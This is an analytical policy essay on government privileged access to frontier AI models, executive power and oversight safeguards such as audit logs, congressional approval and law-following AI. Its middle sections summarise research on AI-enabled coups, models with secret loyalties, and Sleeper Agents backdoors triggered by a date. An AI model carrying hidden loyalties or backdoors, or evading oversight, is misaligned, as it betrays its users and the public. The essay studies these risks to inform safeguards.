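Fifth, privileged access could give a president more control over the executive branch. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and leaves the rest to officials. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts that would check every memo against what the president would probably want. The model could then provide a presidential position on issues the president had never considered, such as wetland permits and organic food labels.

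More complete enforcement would remove some arbitrary and biased decisions if it treated identical violations identically. But Congress set many penalties on the assumption that agencies would ignore minor cases. If an immigration agency identified everyone who had overstayed a visa and acted against them all, the law would become much harsher without a vote in Congress.

Rozenshtein is unconvinced by a common defence of presidential control, that officials ought to follow the president's wishes because the whole country elects the president. The defence has some force against an official who blocks a lawful policy because she dislikes it. But voters elect a president to govern within the law, and a model that accurately predicts what the president wants may still be bad at recognising what the law forbids.

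Legal limits on presidential control may also be weakening. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) describes a debate about the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, which arose from the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Law professor Jack Goldsmith warned that on the broadest reading, the decision "supercharges presidential power". Another law professor, Saikrishna Prakash, agreed that the court seemed to take the broad view, but the two disagreed about how much the case changes.

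Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that his forecast concerns the AI of the next three to five years, not superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Jason DiNapoli, who responded to Rozenshtein in Lawfare, adds that a model built around the Oval Office could affect the records a presidency keeps, which later investigators and historians depend on.

A government could do much of what Rozenshtein fears with publicly available models. DOGE, for example, sorted emails with a model that anyone could download. Privileged access makes the most difference when a task needs a better model than the public has, or when the public version would refuse it. Officials are also more likely to replace staff with a model if they have a guarantee that the developer can't withdraw it.

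### Congress, courts and opponents

A more capable executive is less worrying if the institutions that check it become more capable too. A congressional committee could use AI to search a department's accounts for hidden spending, and a legal charity could use it to help many more people challenge official decisions.

O'Keefe and colleagues nevertheless expect the executive to gain the most. Congress has hundreds of members who disagree with each other, and many care more about their party than about the powers of Congress. The executive also does more kinds of work than the other branches, so it has more chances to use AI.

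Courts may be too slow to stop an agency that uses AI to carry out an unlawful decision. Suppose an agency unlawfully decides to cancel 100,000 people's benefits. If its staff need six weeks to process the cases, a judge may be able to stop them after the first few thousand. If a model processes all the cases overnight, the judge can only order the agency to restore the payments, and by then some people will have missed their rent.

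Exclusive access would give the executive a further advantage, but exclusivity is hard to maintain because several American developers sell similar models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, an opposition party with an open model could complete tasks about half as long as those the government could. Such a model would be good enough to check official statistics or draft a lawsuit.

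This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a government with powerful AI facing opponents who have none. It leaves three problems, however:

- The average gap can hide a larger one in a particular skill. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, guessed that open models would take about eight months to match Mythos at finding software flaws.
- Officials may influence who gets the newest closed models, as they did with the list of trusted partners for Mythos 5.
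- A model is only one part of the government's advantage. An opposition party that runs exactly the same model still has no tax records, no intercepted messages and no police.

Open models can also strengthen the executive. Rozenshtein observes that Meta could not have stopped the government from using Llama, because anyone can download it. Open models therefore narrow the gap in access between a government and its opponents, but they also let the government avoid developers that might object.

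### Secrecy and opaque decisions

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls AI in national security a "double black box" because users often can't tell why an AI system made a recommendation, and national security agencies already do most of their work in secret (*The Double Black Box*, Just Security). Outsiders therefore can't see the decision, and the people who made it may not fully understand it either.

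*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book on the subject, describes how this could hinder particular overseers. A government lawyer deciding whether an operation is legal may be unable to trace the data behind the AI system, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know whether an intelligence report relied on AI, or how much autonomy a weapon had when it hit the wrong target, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

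The secrecy is well documented, and Congress's oversight was weak before AI. In a 2026 lecture reported by Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks described oversight by Congress and the courts as imperfect and reactive. It is harder to say how much AI has weakened that oversight, because outsiders cannot count successful cover-ups.

Public scrutiny can still work. Deeks found two cases in which public objections led agencies to change their plans for AI. Patel notes that Congress required the executive to consider releasing important opinions of the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. The released opinions showed how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had followed the rules, which suggests that the government can disclose more than it often claims.

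A computer system can also leave better evidence than people do, because it can record every request, while officials can agree on an improper plan in an unrecorded conversation. But the records help only if someone outside the chain of command can read them, and the executive usually decides who may see classified material.

Opaque and fast systems can also reduce the president's control. Rozenshtein imagines an American system that detects a foreign intrusion into the electricity grid before dawn and counterattacks within minutes, under rules that officials approved in advance. The president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from television later that day. In this scenario, power has moved from both elected branches to the people who wrote the rules and built the system.

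### Pressure on developers

A developer may be one of the few organisations outside the government that know how officials are using a model. But it also needs export permission, grid connections and security clearances, so it has reasons not to antagonise officials.

The Anthropic dispute gives some evidence of how this works. The two courts disagreed about whether officials were punishing the company for its public criticism. Either way, other developers could see that they might lose far more than one contract by disagreeing with officials.

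We don't know whether they have kept quiet as a result. Rivals took on the Pentagon's classified work, but they may simply have wanted the business, and Anthropic itself kept criticising the government.

Patel doubts that AI companies would restrain national security agencies even without such pressure, since the companies have promoted AI as essential to national security and warned that regulation would hold back innovation. She wrote this in July 2025, before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The refusal shows that a company will sometimes object, but one example in several years of military contracts isn't much to rely on.

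### The Forethought study of AI-enabled coups

The most extreme version of the argument appears in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI on society. They ask how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take control of a country illegitimately. They identify three risk factors:

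- **AI that is loyal to one leader.** A head of state or company chief could have AI systems built to obey that person instead of the law or the institution.
- **AI with secret loyalties.** Someone could train a system to appear to serve its users while it really served someone else. Such a system might pass the buyer's tests.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could control AI that was much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons research or cyberattacks.

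The study's scenarios follow from these factors. A head of state might fill the armed forces with AI systems that obey only him, so that he no longer needs soldiers who could refuse orders. The head of an AI company might secretly make AI systems loyal to himself before the military buys them. An elected leader might use AI to gradually weaken opponents, courts and the press until elections no longer threaten him.

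Privileged access contributes most directly to the exclusive-access risk. It can also contribute to the risk of loyalty to one leader if a developer customises models for the executive and removes the models' refusals. It could either reduce or increase the risk of secret loyalties, because government testers with deep access to a model might discover a hidden loyalty, but officials with the same access might be able to add one.

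The study relies on the history of coups and on forecasts of AI progress, since nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup. Many of its scenarios assume AI that can match or outperform the best human experts in several important fields, which may take longer to develop than the study predicts. The study explains how an AI-enabled coup might happen but does not measure the probability of one.

There is more direct evidence for hidden behaviour in models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. But a model that responds to a date is much simpler than one that secretly works for a politician over many months.

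### Would weaker state access be safer?

If governments had little access to frontier models, the power that comes with these models would remain with the companies that make them, which pose different dangers than states do.

| | The executive branch | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its leaders | Voters, or people whom voters elected | Founders, shareholders and directors |
| When it gets a new model | After the developer | First |
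| Influence over training | Limited, mainly through contracts | Almost complete |
| Means of coercion | Police, prisons, taxes and armed forces | None of its own, though it can withdraw a service |
| Main outside checks | Elections, legislatures, courts and the press | Regulators, courts, competitors, customers and the press |

A developer that wanted political power would have the model months before officials did, and might be able to hide its intentions in the model's training. Without access to test the model, the government would have to trust the developer.

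Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if progress became extremely fast after someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first project to build it might be able to decide what happened to the rest of the world, including whether to share its power. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought calls this scenario speculative and says it depends on how fast, large and concentrated the progress is. If four developers reached AGI within a few months of each other, perhaps none of them would ever have that much power.

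Weak state access therefore does leave companies in charge, but this is mostly a reason to give governments access for testing. A government can find out whether a developer has hidden something in a model without secretly using the model on its own citizens.

The most dangerous arrangement may be close cooperation between the leaders of a state and an AI company. A developer can shape a model and knows more about it than the government does, but it lacks the government's power to imprison people. Working together, they make up for what each lacks, and each has much less reason to expose the other.

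Another objection is that rival states will gain if democracies restrict their own governments. Rozenshtein himself describes China as far ahead in using AI for surveillance and propaganda. A democracy whose armed forces had much weaker AI than an aggressive neighbour's would be in danger, even if it had protected its citizens well from their own government.

The need to deter foreign armies is a good argument for giving armies and intelligence agencies excellent models. Using those models against domestic opponents doesn't serve that purpose. Some safeguards do create military risks, though. If an agency has to tell 50 more legislators and staff about a secret system, foreign spies have 50 more people to target.

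### One national project or several?

The fullest form of state access would be a single national project in which the leading developers worked under government direction. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) consider what would happen if Western governments centralised development this way.

A single project could pool chips and researchers, and Western developers would have less reason to neglect safety to beat each other. It would also give spies fewer targets. If three companies have similar models, spies need to break into only the least secure company. But a single project would concentrate power and probably reduce innovation, and its staff and overseers would have no competing model to check the project's claims against.

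A large Western lead over China might let a centralised project slow down and take more care, or it might make China speed up. In the version on its website, Forethought guesses that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

The essay *AI centralization and the one ring* deliberately presents only the case against a single project, but it still concedes that several independent projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Competition therefore protects against concentrated power but may make an accident with advanced AI more likely. Someone who thinks an accident is the greater danger could reasonably prefer a single project despite the political risk.

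In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a compromise in which the United States and its allies would run a joint project with private companies, using access to advanced chips to encourage others to take part. He argues that this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. An ally with a real vote could object if a president wanted to use the project against domestic opponents, though it might choose not to if it depended on the United States for its chips.

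Centralisation could also happen without anyone choosing it. If rising training costs left only two companies at the frontier, and both depended on the government for electricity and permits, the political effect might be close to that of a national project.

A few people wrote much of the work on these questions. Davidson and Hadshar wrote about both the single project and AI-enabled coups, and Rozenshtein is one of the three lawyers who predict that AI will empower the executive. When these works agree, it is often because the same people wrote them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

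### Three outcomes of different likelihood

A government spying on its critics and a government abolishing elections are outcomes that need different conditions and differ greatly in likelihood, but warnings about AI and political power often group them together.

| Outcome | What it would take | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents gain an electoral or surveillance advantage | Ordinary AI tools, government data and weak rules | Agencies buy personal data, and models can analyse it |
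| The executive outgrows its checks | AI in many agencies, secrecy, and a legislature and courts that fail to respond | Secrecy and weak oversight, but limited automation |
| A small group seizes power outright | AI that can replace soldiers and officials, with few people in control of it | No known case |

The most likely outcome is that incumbents gain an advantage, and something like this may have happened in places. Rozenshtein cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose AI system monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies. He says the Chinese government has used it against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. The documents can show what the system was for, but they are weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

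Even a small effect could matter in a close election. If government messages persuaded one voter in 200 to switch from the opposition to the governing party, the margin would move by one percentage point. Opposition parties can use AI too, which would cancel some of the effect, but they can't send messages through official channels or draw on government records. Voters can still remove a government that has this advantage, as long as elections remain reasonably fair.

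The executive could also outgrow its checks, which is less likely but quite plausible. This would probably happen gradually, through many decisions that each seemed sensible. One agency might replace its analysts, another might classify how its model works, and Congress might put off a hearing. Nobody would be able to say exactly when the checks stopped working. The change would be hard to reverse, because a new government that wanted independent officials would first have to hire and train them.

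An outright seizure of power is the least likely of the three because it would require several unusual conditions at once. In August 1991, hardline Soviet leaders tried to take control of the government, but their forces did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that obeyed without question would remove the risk of soldiers refusing orders, but today's armies still depend on people. The plotters would also need to keep control of the systems while rival officials, developers and foreign governments tried to stop them.

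If a seizure of power required four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all four would hold is about 6%. These numbers are illustrative, and real conditions are not independent. For example, a government that had already escaped oversight by its legislature and courts would find it much easier to build forces loyal to one person. Even a very small chance deserves attention, because voters may be unable to reverse the result later.

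## Terms that keep privileged access under control

A drafter who wants a government to have excellent AI without concentrating power can choose from seven safeguards. Each requires giving up some speed, money or secrecy. Each can also stop working even while everyone follows the letter of the agreement, so the drafter should decide in advance what evidence would show that a safeguard has failed.

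### Several suppliers and a right to leave

An agency that can switch between developers depends less on any one of them, so it has less reason to punish a company that refuses a request. In his June memorandum, President Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the best models from several vendors, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

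The agency has to test and secure more than one model and train staff to use each. If it spends $100 million a year on its main model and $15 million on keeping a second one ready, it pays 15% extra for a backup it may never use. Managers who need to save money will be tempted to cut the backup.

Using more than one supplier fails as a safeguard if the suppliers aren't independent, for example because their models run in the same company's data centres. It also protects the agency better than it protects the public, since an agency refused by one developer can take the same request to another. An auditor can check whether the safeguard works by asking when the agency last moved a real task between models and how long the move took. The Pentagon had agreements with three other developers when it dropped Anthropic, but still gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products.

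A right to leave might let the developer end the agreement with 180 days' notice and keep every permit and benefit it got outside the agreement. The notice period gives the agency time to switch to another model, but the agency may still lose a capability that no other model has.

The right is hard to protect because the penalty can come from another part of the government. A contract with the Pentagon doesn't stop the Commerce Department from sending an export-control letter. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that good motives don't protect a developer under the 2018 supply-chain act either. Congress could amend the act so that a developer's openly disclosed usage limit does not by itself count as a supply-chain risk.

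One warning sign is that a company starts losing unrelated licences or contracts soon after it objects to something. Another is that developers stop asking for limits, which outsiders would notice only if they could read the contracts.

### Equal access for legislatures, courts and auditors

Legislators and auditors need access to the same model as the executive, on the same day, so they can check what it can do. They also need the agency's records to check what officials did with it, such as whether they used it on protesters. With the records alone, a committee may not understand how much the model contributed.

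A court could appoint an expert with a security clearance to repeat an agency's analysis and report whether the model gives the same answer, so judges would rarely need to run a model themselves.

Every additional institution with a copy of the model gives spies another target. Legislators might also leak results for party advantage. Both risks are smaller if the auditors use the model on secure government premises and don't take a copy away.

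Equal access may fail in practice. Congress might receive the ordinary public version while the agency uses one with fewer refusals, or it might get the same model but have no staff who can test it. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, are also vulnerable because the president can dismiss them. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, is better protected because the president can't dismiss its leader on his own. If no auditor publishes a finding that relied on the model within a year, the access probably isn't working.

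Thresholds can also exclude the systems that most need an audit. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year. A powerful model that 30 people used to decide whom to investigate would fall below the threshold.

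### Limits in statute and the bills before Congress

An agency and a developer can change a contract between themselves, but only Congress can change a statute, and a statute applies whichever developer supplies the model. Statutes are slow to correct, however, so an overly broad ban may block useful work for years. A vague ban leaves the agency's own lawyers to decide what it forbids.

Waivers often show whether a limit still has force. Under the 2026 act, when the Pentagon waives its directive on autonomous weapons, it must send congressional committees an unclassified notice within 30 days giving the reason and expected duration. Frequent waivers would suggest that the directive had become optional. If there were none, the Pentagon might be obeying the directive, or its lawyers might have interpreted it so loosely that the Pentagon never needed a waiver.

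The main proposal of 2026 is in the Senate's draft of the next defence authorisation act. The Armed Services Committee approved the draft in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI:

- Human operators must be able to supervise a system and stop it.
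- The system must keep records of the data and logic it uses to select targets.
- The department must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also ban using this technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The committee took most of the draft's text from a bill by two Democratic senators, Coons and Reed. Their summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), describes the ban as covering "warrantless" monitoring of people reasonably believed to be in the country.

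That wording might close the gap for purchased data, because agencies usually buy location records without a warrant. But department lawyers could argue that sorting records the government already owns isn't monitoring. The Arms Control Association finds the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. The text also applies only to the Pentagon, so the FBI or an immigration agency could still do the same work.

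MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes bills from other senators. Adam Schiff's bill would protect staff who report misuse of AI and require a new review when an AI system changes significantly. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions". The Senate referred Gillibrand's *S. 4656* (2026) and Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* to the Armed Services Committee. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

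The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. It includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In its statement *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the House draft for not strengthening human control over autonomous weapons. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed in July, so the full Senate never debated it. Staff from both chambers still started merging the two bills in September.

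Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Until they did, nobody outside the talks could say whether the Senate's limits on AI had survived. Congress has passed this bill every year for half a century, but the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee was unsure whether the president would sign a compromise, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

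Investment in a company's shares is one of the benefits that the state can offer. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reports that the Senate committee also wants an oversight board and briefings for the Pentagon's investments of this kind.

### Logs that the agency can't quietly change

Software can make a log tamper-resistant by giving each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. A skilled person could recalculate them all, so the agency should send the newest fingerprint every hour to an inspector outside its chain of command. The inspector could then detect a change to older entries without having read any of them.

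Random checks are unlikely to find rare misuse. Suppose an agency's staff make 10 million requests a year and an inspector reads 1,000 at random. If one request in every thousand breaks the rules, the inspector has a 63% chance of seeing at least one violation. If only 100 of the 10 million break the rules, the chance is 1%. The inspector therefore needs to be able to search the log by user, by subject and by the people the requests concern.

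A complete log of an intelligence agency's questions to the model would be very valuable to a foreign spy. Storing it securely is expensive, and some officials may avoid asking useful but embarrassing questions if they are recorded. The agency can reduce the risk of a spy getting the log by keeping it on its own premises and letting the inspector read it there.

The most serious failure is running a copy of the model without a log. An inspector can look for unlogged copies by comparing the logged requests with the computing time the agency used. If the agency's machines ran the model for 1,000 hours and the logged requests account for only 700, the other 300 need an explanation.

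Schiff's bill and the Senate draft would both require records of how AI systems select targets. As reported, neither would give an inspector outside the department a right to read those records.

### Fair partner lists and real expiry dates

When officials influence who gets a model early, they can publish the conditions for access and decide each application by a deadline. Applicants they refuse should get a written reason and be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the decision. If the reason is classified, a lawyer with a security clearance can see it on the applicant's behalf.

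Appeals have to be fast, because a six-week appeal is no use to an applicant if the restricted preview lasts two weeks. The terms could set a ten-day limit on appeals and admit successful applicants to the next preview if they have missed the current one.

Publishing the conditions for access helps dishonest applicants as well as honest ones, because a front company for a foreign army can use them to pose as a water utility. Officials can publish what an applicant must prove while keeping secret how they check it. If no applicant ever wins an appeal, the system has probably failed.

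An expiry date forces someone to justify continuing an arrangement, but it also makes planning harder. An agency may hesitate to train staff on a model it might lose in two years. Access could also end during an operation, and a short extension for work already under way deals with that problem.

Who decides whether to renew an agency's privileged access matters more than when that access expires. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, but more than 40 are still in force because the president would lose powers by letting them lapse. Congress or an independent body should therefore decide on renewal, with evidence of how the agency used the access. The expiry date has become a formality if renewals pass without any change to the terms or any discussion of that evidence.

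Oversight can expire too. Coons and Reed would require annual reports to Congress only through 2037. Drafters should make sure the reports continue for as long as the access does.

### Congress approving deployments one by one

Written rules can't anticipate every choice that shapes how an AI system behaves. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a plan to address this and compares it to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If a few AI systems did nearly all the work of a department, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

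The plan would work as follows:

1. **Congress names the sensitive areas.** O'Keefe calls these Protected Use Cases. His candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and domestic military deployments.
2. **Congress bans AI in those areas by default.** It makes exceptions for testing and development, and for low-risk types of system, possibly including "narrow" AI that does only one kind of task.
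3. **The executive builds and tests a prototype.** Congress provides a generous budget, so that vendors will take part even though it may reject the result.
4. **The president submits a specific proposal.** It describes the models, safeguards, test results, authorised users, and permitted and forbidden uses.
5. **Congress negotiates and votes.** It approves the deployment through an ordinary law, which can include an expiry date and make the approval void if the agency breaks a condition.
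6. **The ban still applies to everything else.** Officials who deliberately break it, and vendors who deliberately help them, face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines purchased data, security-camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications to find possible crimes. It might uncover thousands of real offences, but a government could also use it to examine all its opponents and none of its friends. A defendant would find it very hard to prove that prosecutors had singled him out.

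Congress would need its own experts to judge the proposals. O'Keefe wants a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and some shared nonpartisan staff. The staff would review others' tests and run some of their own, including on classified systems.

He accepts that the best objection is that Congress is gridlocked, polarised and short of technical knowledge. He replies that an executive transformed by AI without stronger oversight would probably be a disaster, and that Congress already makes detailed decisions about major weapons purchases.

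That answer is persuasive for a handful of very powerful systems, but the plan has two other difficulties. One is that approval could be too slow. If it takes nine months and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the newest model will handle tasks nearly five times as long as the approved model can by the time the law passes. Congress could allow upgrades in advance, as O'Keefe suggests for routine maintenance, but replacing the underlying model may change the behaviour that Congress approved.

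Approval is also hard to withdraw. A majority in Congress that regretted its decision would have to pass another law, and the president could veto it. With an expiry date, approval ends unless Congress renews it. The plan should therefore require an expiry date for every approval, whereas O'Keefe recommends one mainly for particularly risky cases. The criminal penalties are also weaker than they look, because the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to prosecute.

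Under the AI Overwatch Act, which negotiators have attached to the defence bill, an AI chip export would go ahead if Congress did nothing, whereas a deployment under O'Keefe's plan would not. The original House bill would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain AI chip exports, and Congress could have blocked a licence by enacting a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The president can veto such a resolution.

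### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In 2025 O'Keefe and co-authors proposed that governments should use AI built to follow the law. LawAI, which held a workshop on the idea that August, describes such systems as agents designed to refuse illegal orders and to refuse to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. For example, an order to find out who leaked a document may be legal, but the model should still refuse to break into a journalist's email to do it.

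O'Keefe and his co-authors would require AI systems to be designed to follow the law, at least in certain government uses. This would restore the possibility that an illegal order is refused, which disappears when obedient AI replaces officials.

A model that refuses unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones too. Suppose it receives a million orders a year, of which 100 are unlawful. It catches 95 of those and wrongly refuses one in every thousand lawful orders. About 1,000 of its refusals would then be mistaken, or 91% of the total. Officials would soon want a way to override refusals, and if they used it without reading the model's reasons, the safeguard would have failed.

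A deeper objection is that someone must decide what the law means. There are several candidates, and none is fully satisfactory:

- **The executive's lawyers.** They know the agency's work, but a president who wanted to break the law could appoint lawyers who would call his plan legal.
- **The developer.** It is independent of the president, but a private company would then decide how far elected officials' powers extend.
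- **The courts.** They have the authority, but American federal courts decide actual disputes and don't advise on a plan beforehand.
- **The model.** It could predict how a court would rule, but some questions have no predictable answer. Two federal courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic, even after months of argument.

One workable compromise treats clear and unclear cases differently. The model would refuse an order that breaks a clear prohibition or a court's ruling. If the law was uncertain, it would pause any step that officials couldn't reverse, ask a named official for a written decision, and record the answer where an outside inspector could read it. This leaves some power with the executive's lawyers but prevents them from using it in secret.

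Lawful abuses would remain. O'Keefe acknowledges that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI will be good at finding them, which is one reason he also proposes congressional approval. A developer would also take a risk by building in refusals on its own initiative, because the D.C. Circuit counts training a model to refuse tasks as "manipulating" it. If Congress required the refusals, the developer would have a much better defence.

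### An invented deal

In a hypothetical deal, a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue gets $5 billion of it from government support, along with relief from state law. In exchange, the executive branch gets 60 days of exclusive use of each new model, a version with fewer refusals, and a veto over the developer's other customers. The deal has no terms on permitted uses, expiry or outside oversight.

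| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the state give? | $5 billion a year, and relief from state law that nobody has priced |
| What access does it obtain? | Exclusive early use and a less restricted version, with no end date |
| For which uses? | Anything lawful, from testing to military operations |
| Who else is admitted, and who chooses them? | Anyone the executive doesn't veto |
| Who can refuse or leave, and at what cost? | The developer can, if it can survive without the support |
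| Who outside the executive can see the arrangement? | Nobody has a right to |

The developer gets $5 billion of its $20 billion in revenue, or 25%, from the government. If its costs are $18 billion, it makes a $2 billion profit with that support and a $3 billion loss without it. Relief from state law increases the dependence. If complying with state rules would cost another $1 billion, leaving the deal would cost the developer $6 billion, equivalent to 30% of its revenue.

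The veto is the worst term. The executive could use it to keep the model from Congress's auditors, an opposition party or a newspaper, which are the groups most likely to discover officials abusing the other terms. The next worst is the version with fewer refusals, because no clause limits its use and the developer can't risk objecting. The 60 days of exclusive use are less dangerous, though if the developer releases a model every four months, then for about half the year the executive will have a model that nobody else can use.

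| Original term | Redraft | Security benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion in support | $4 billion comes from programmes open to any qualified developer, under rules set by Congress. $1 billion comes from ordinary contracts | Officials can't use the money to get urgent help |
| Relief from state law | Federal minimum standards apply to every developer, and states may enforce laws that are at least as protective | Differing state rules may delay some models |
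| 60 days of exclusive use | 30 days for testing and named defensive tasks. Congress's auditors and two independent testers get the model on the same day | A shorter lead, no secret offensive use during it, and more places from which the model could leak |
| Fewer refusals | The developer removes refusals that block an agreed list of lawful tasks. The model still refuses warrantless tracking of people in the country. An outside inspector reads the logs | Delay when an emergency needs something that isn't on the list |
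| Veto over customers | Officials may object during the preview because of weak security or foreign military ties. They give reasons within ten days, and the customer may appeal. Legislatures, courts and auditors are exempt | Officials can't exclude a customer on a suspicion they can't support |
| No expiry or exit terms | The deal ends after two years unless Congress renews it. The developer may leave with 180 days' notice | Less certainty that the model will remain available |

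The developer would still get a quarter of its revenue from the state, but officials could withdraw only $1 billion of it on their own, or 5% of total revenue, down from $5 billion. Kasanmascheff reports that the new wording on state law resembles the outline Representative Lori Trahan published in November for a House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

Some of the security losses are small. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a 60-day lead means having models that can complete tasks about 1.41 times as long on average, and a 30-day lead about 1.19 times as long. If the auditors' office and the two testers each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the model, together they add a leak risk of about 1.5%.

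Other losses could be serious. Suppose the model finds a flaw in a hostile army's communications on the third day. Under the original deal, an intelligence agency could exploit the flaw for eight weeks before anyone else had the model. Under the redraft, the agency would have to wait until the preview ended and then seek approval for operational use, and by then the army might have repaired its equipment. An emergency exception could let a cabinet secretary approve one named operation for 72 hours and require notice to the congressional intelligence committees within a day. The exception would recover part of the benefit, but officials could abuse it, so the outside inspector should review every use.

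If the government insisted on keeping one of its original terms, the developer should concede the 60 days of exclusive use and refuse the veto. The exclusive period ends by itself, and auditors can then examine what officials did during it, whereas a veto with no end date could keep the auditors from ever getting the model.
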